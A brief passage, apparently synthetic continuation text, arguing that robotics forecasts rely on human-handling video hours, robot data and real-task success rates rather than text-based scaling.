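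Forecasts for robots need a separate calculation, based mainly on the hours of footage showing people handling objects, the amount of robot data and the success rate on real tasks. A forecaster could expect rapid progress in robotics even while assuming that video can't replace any text.
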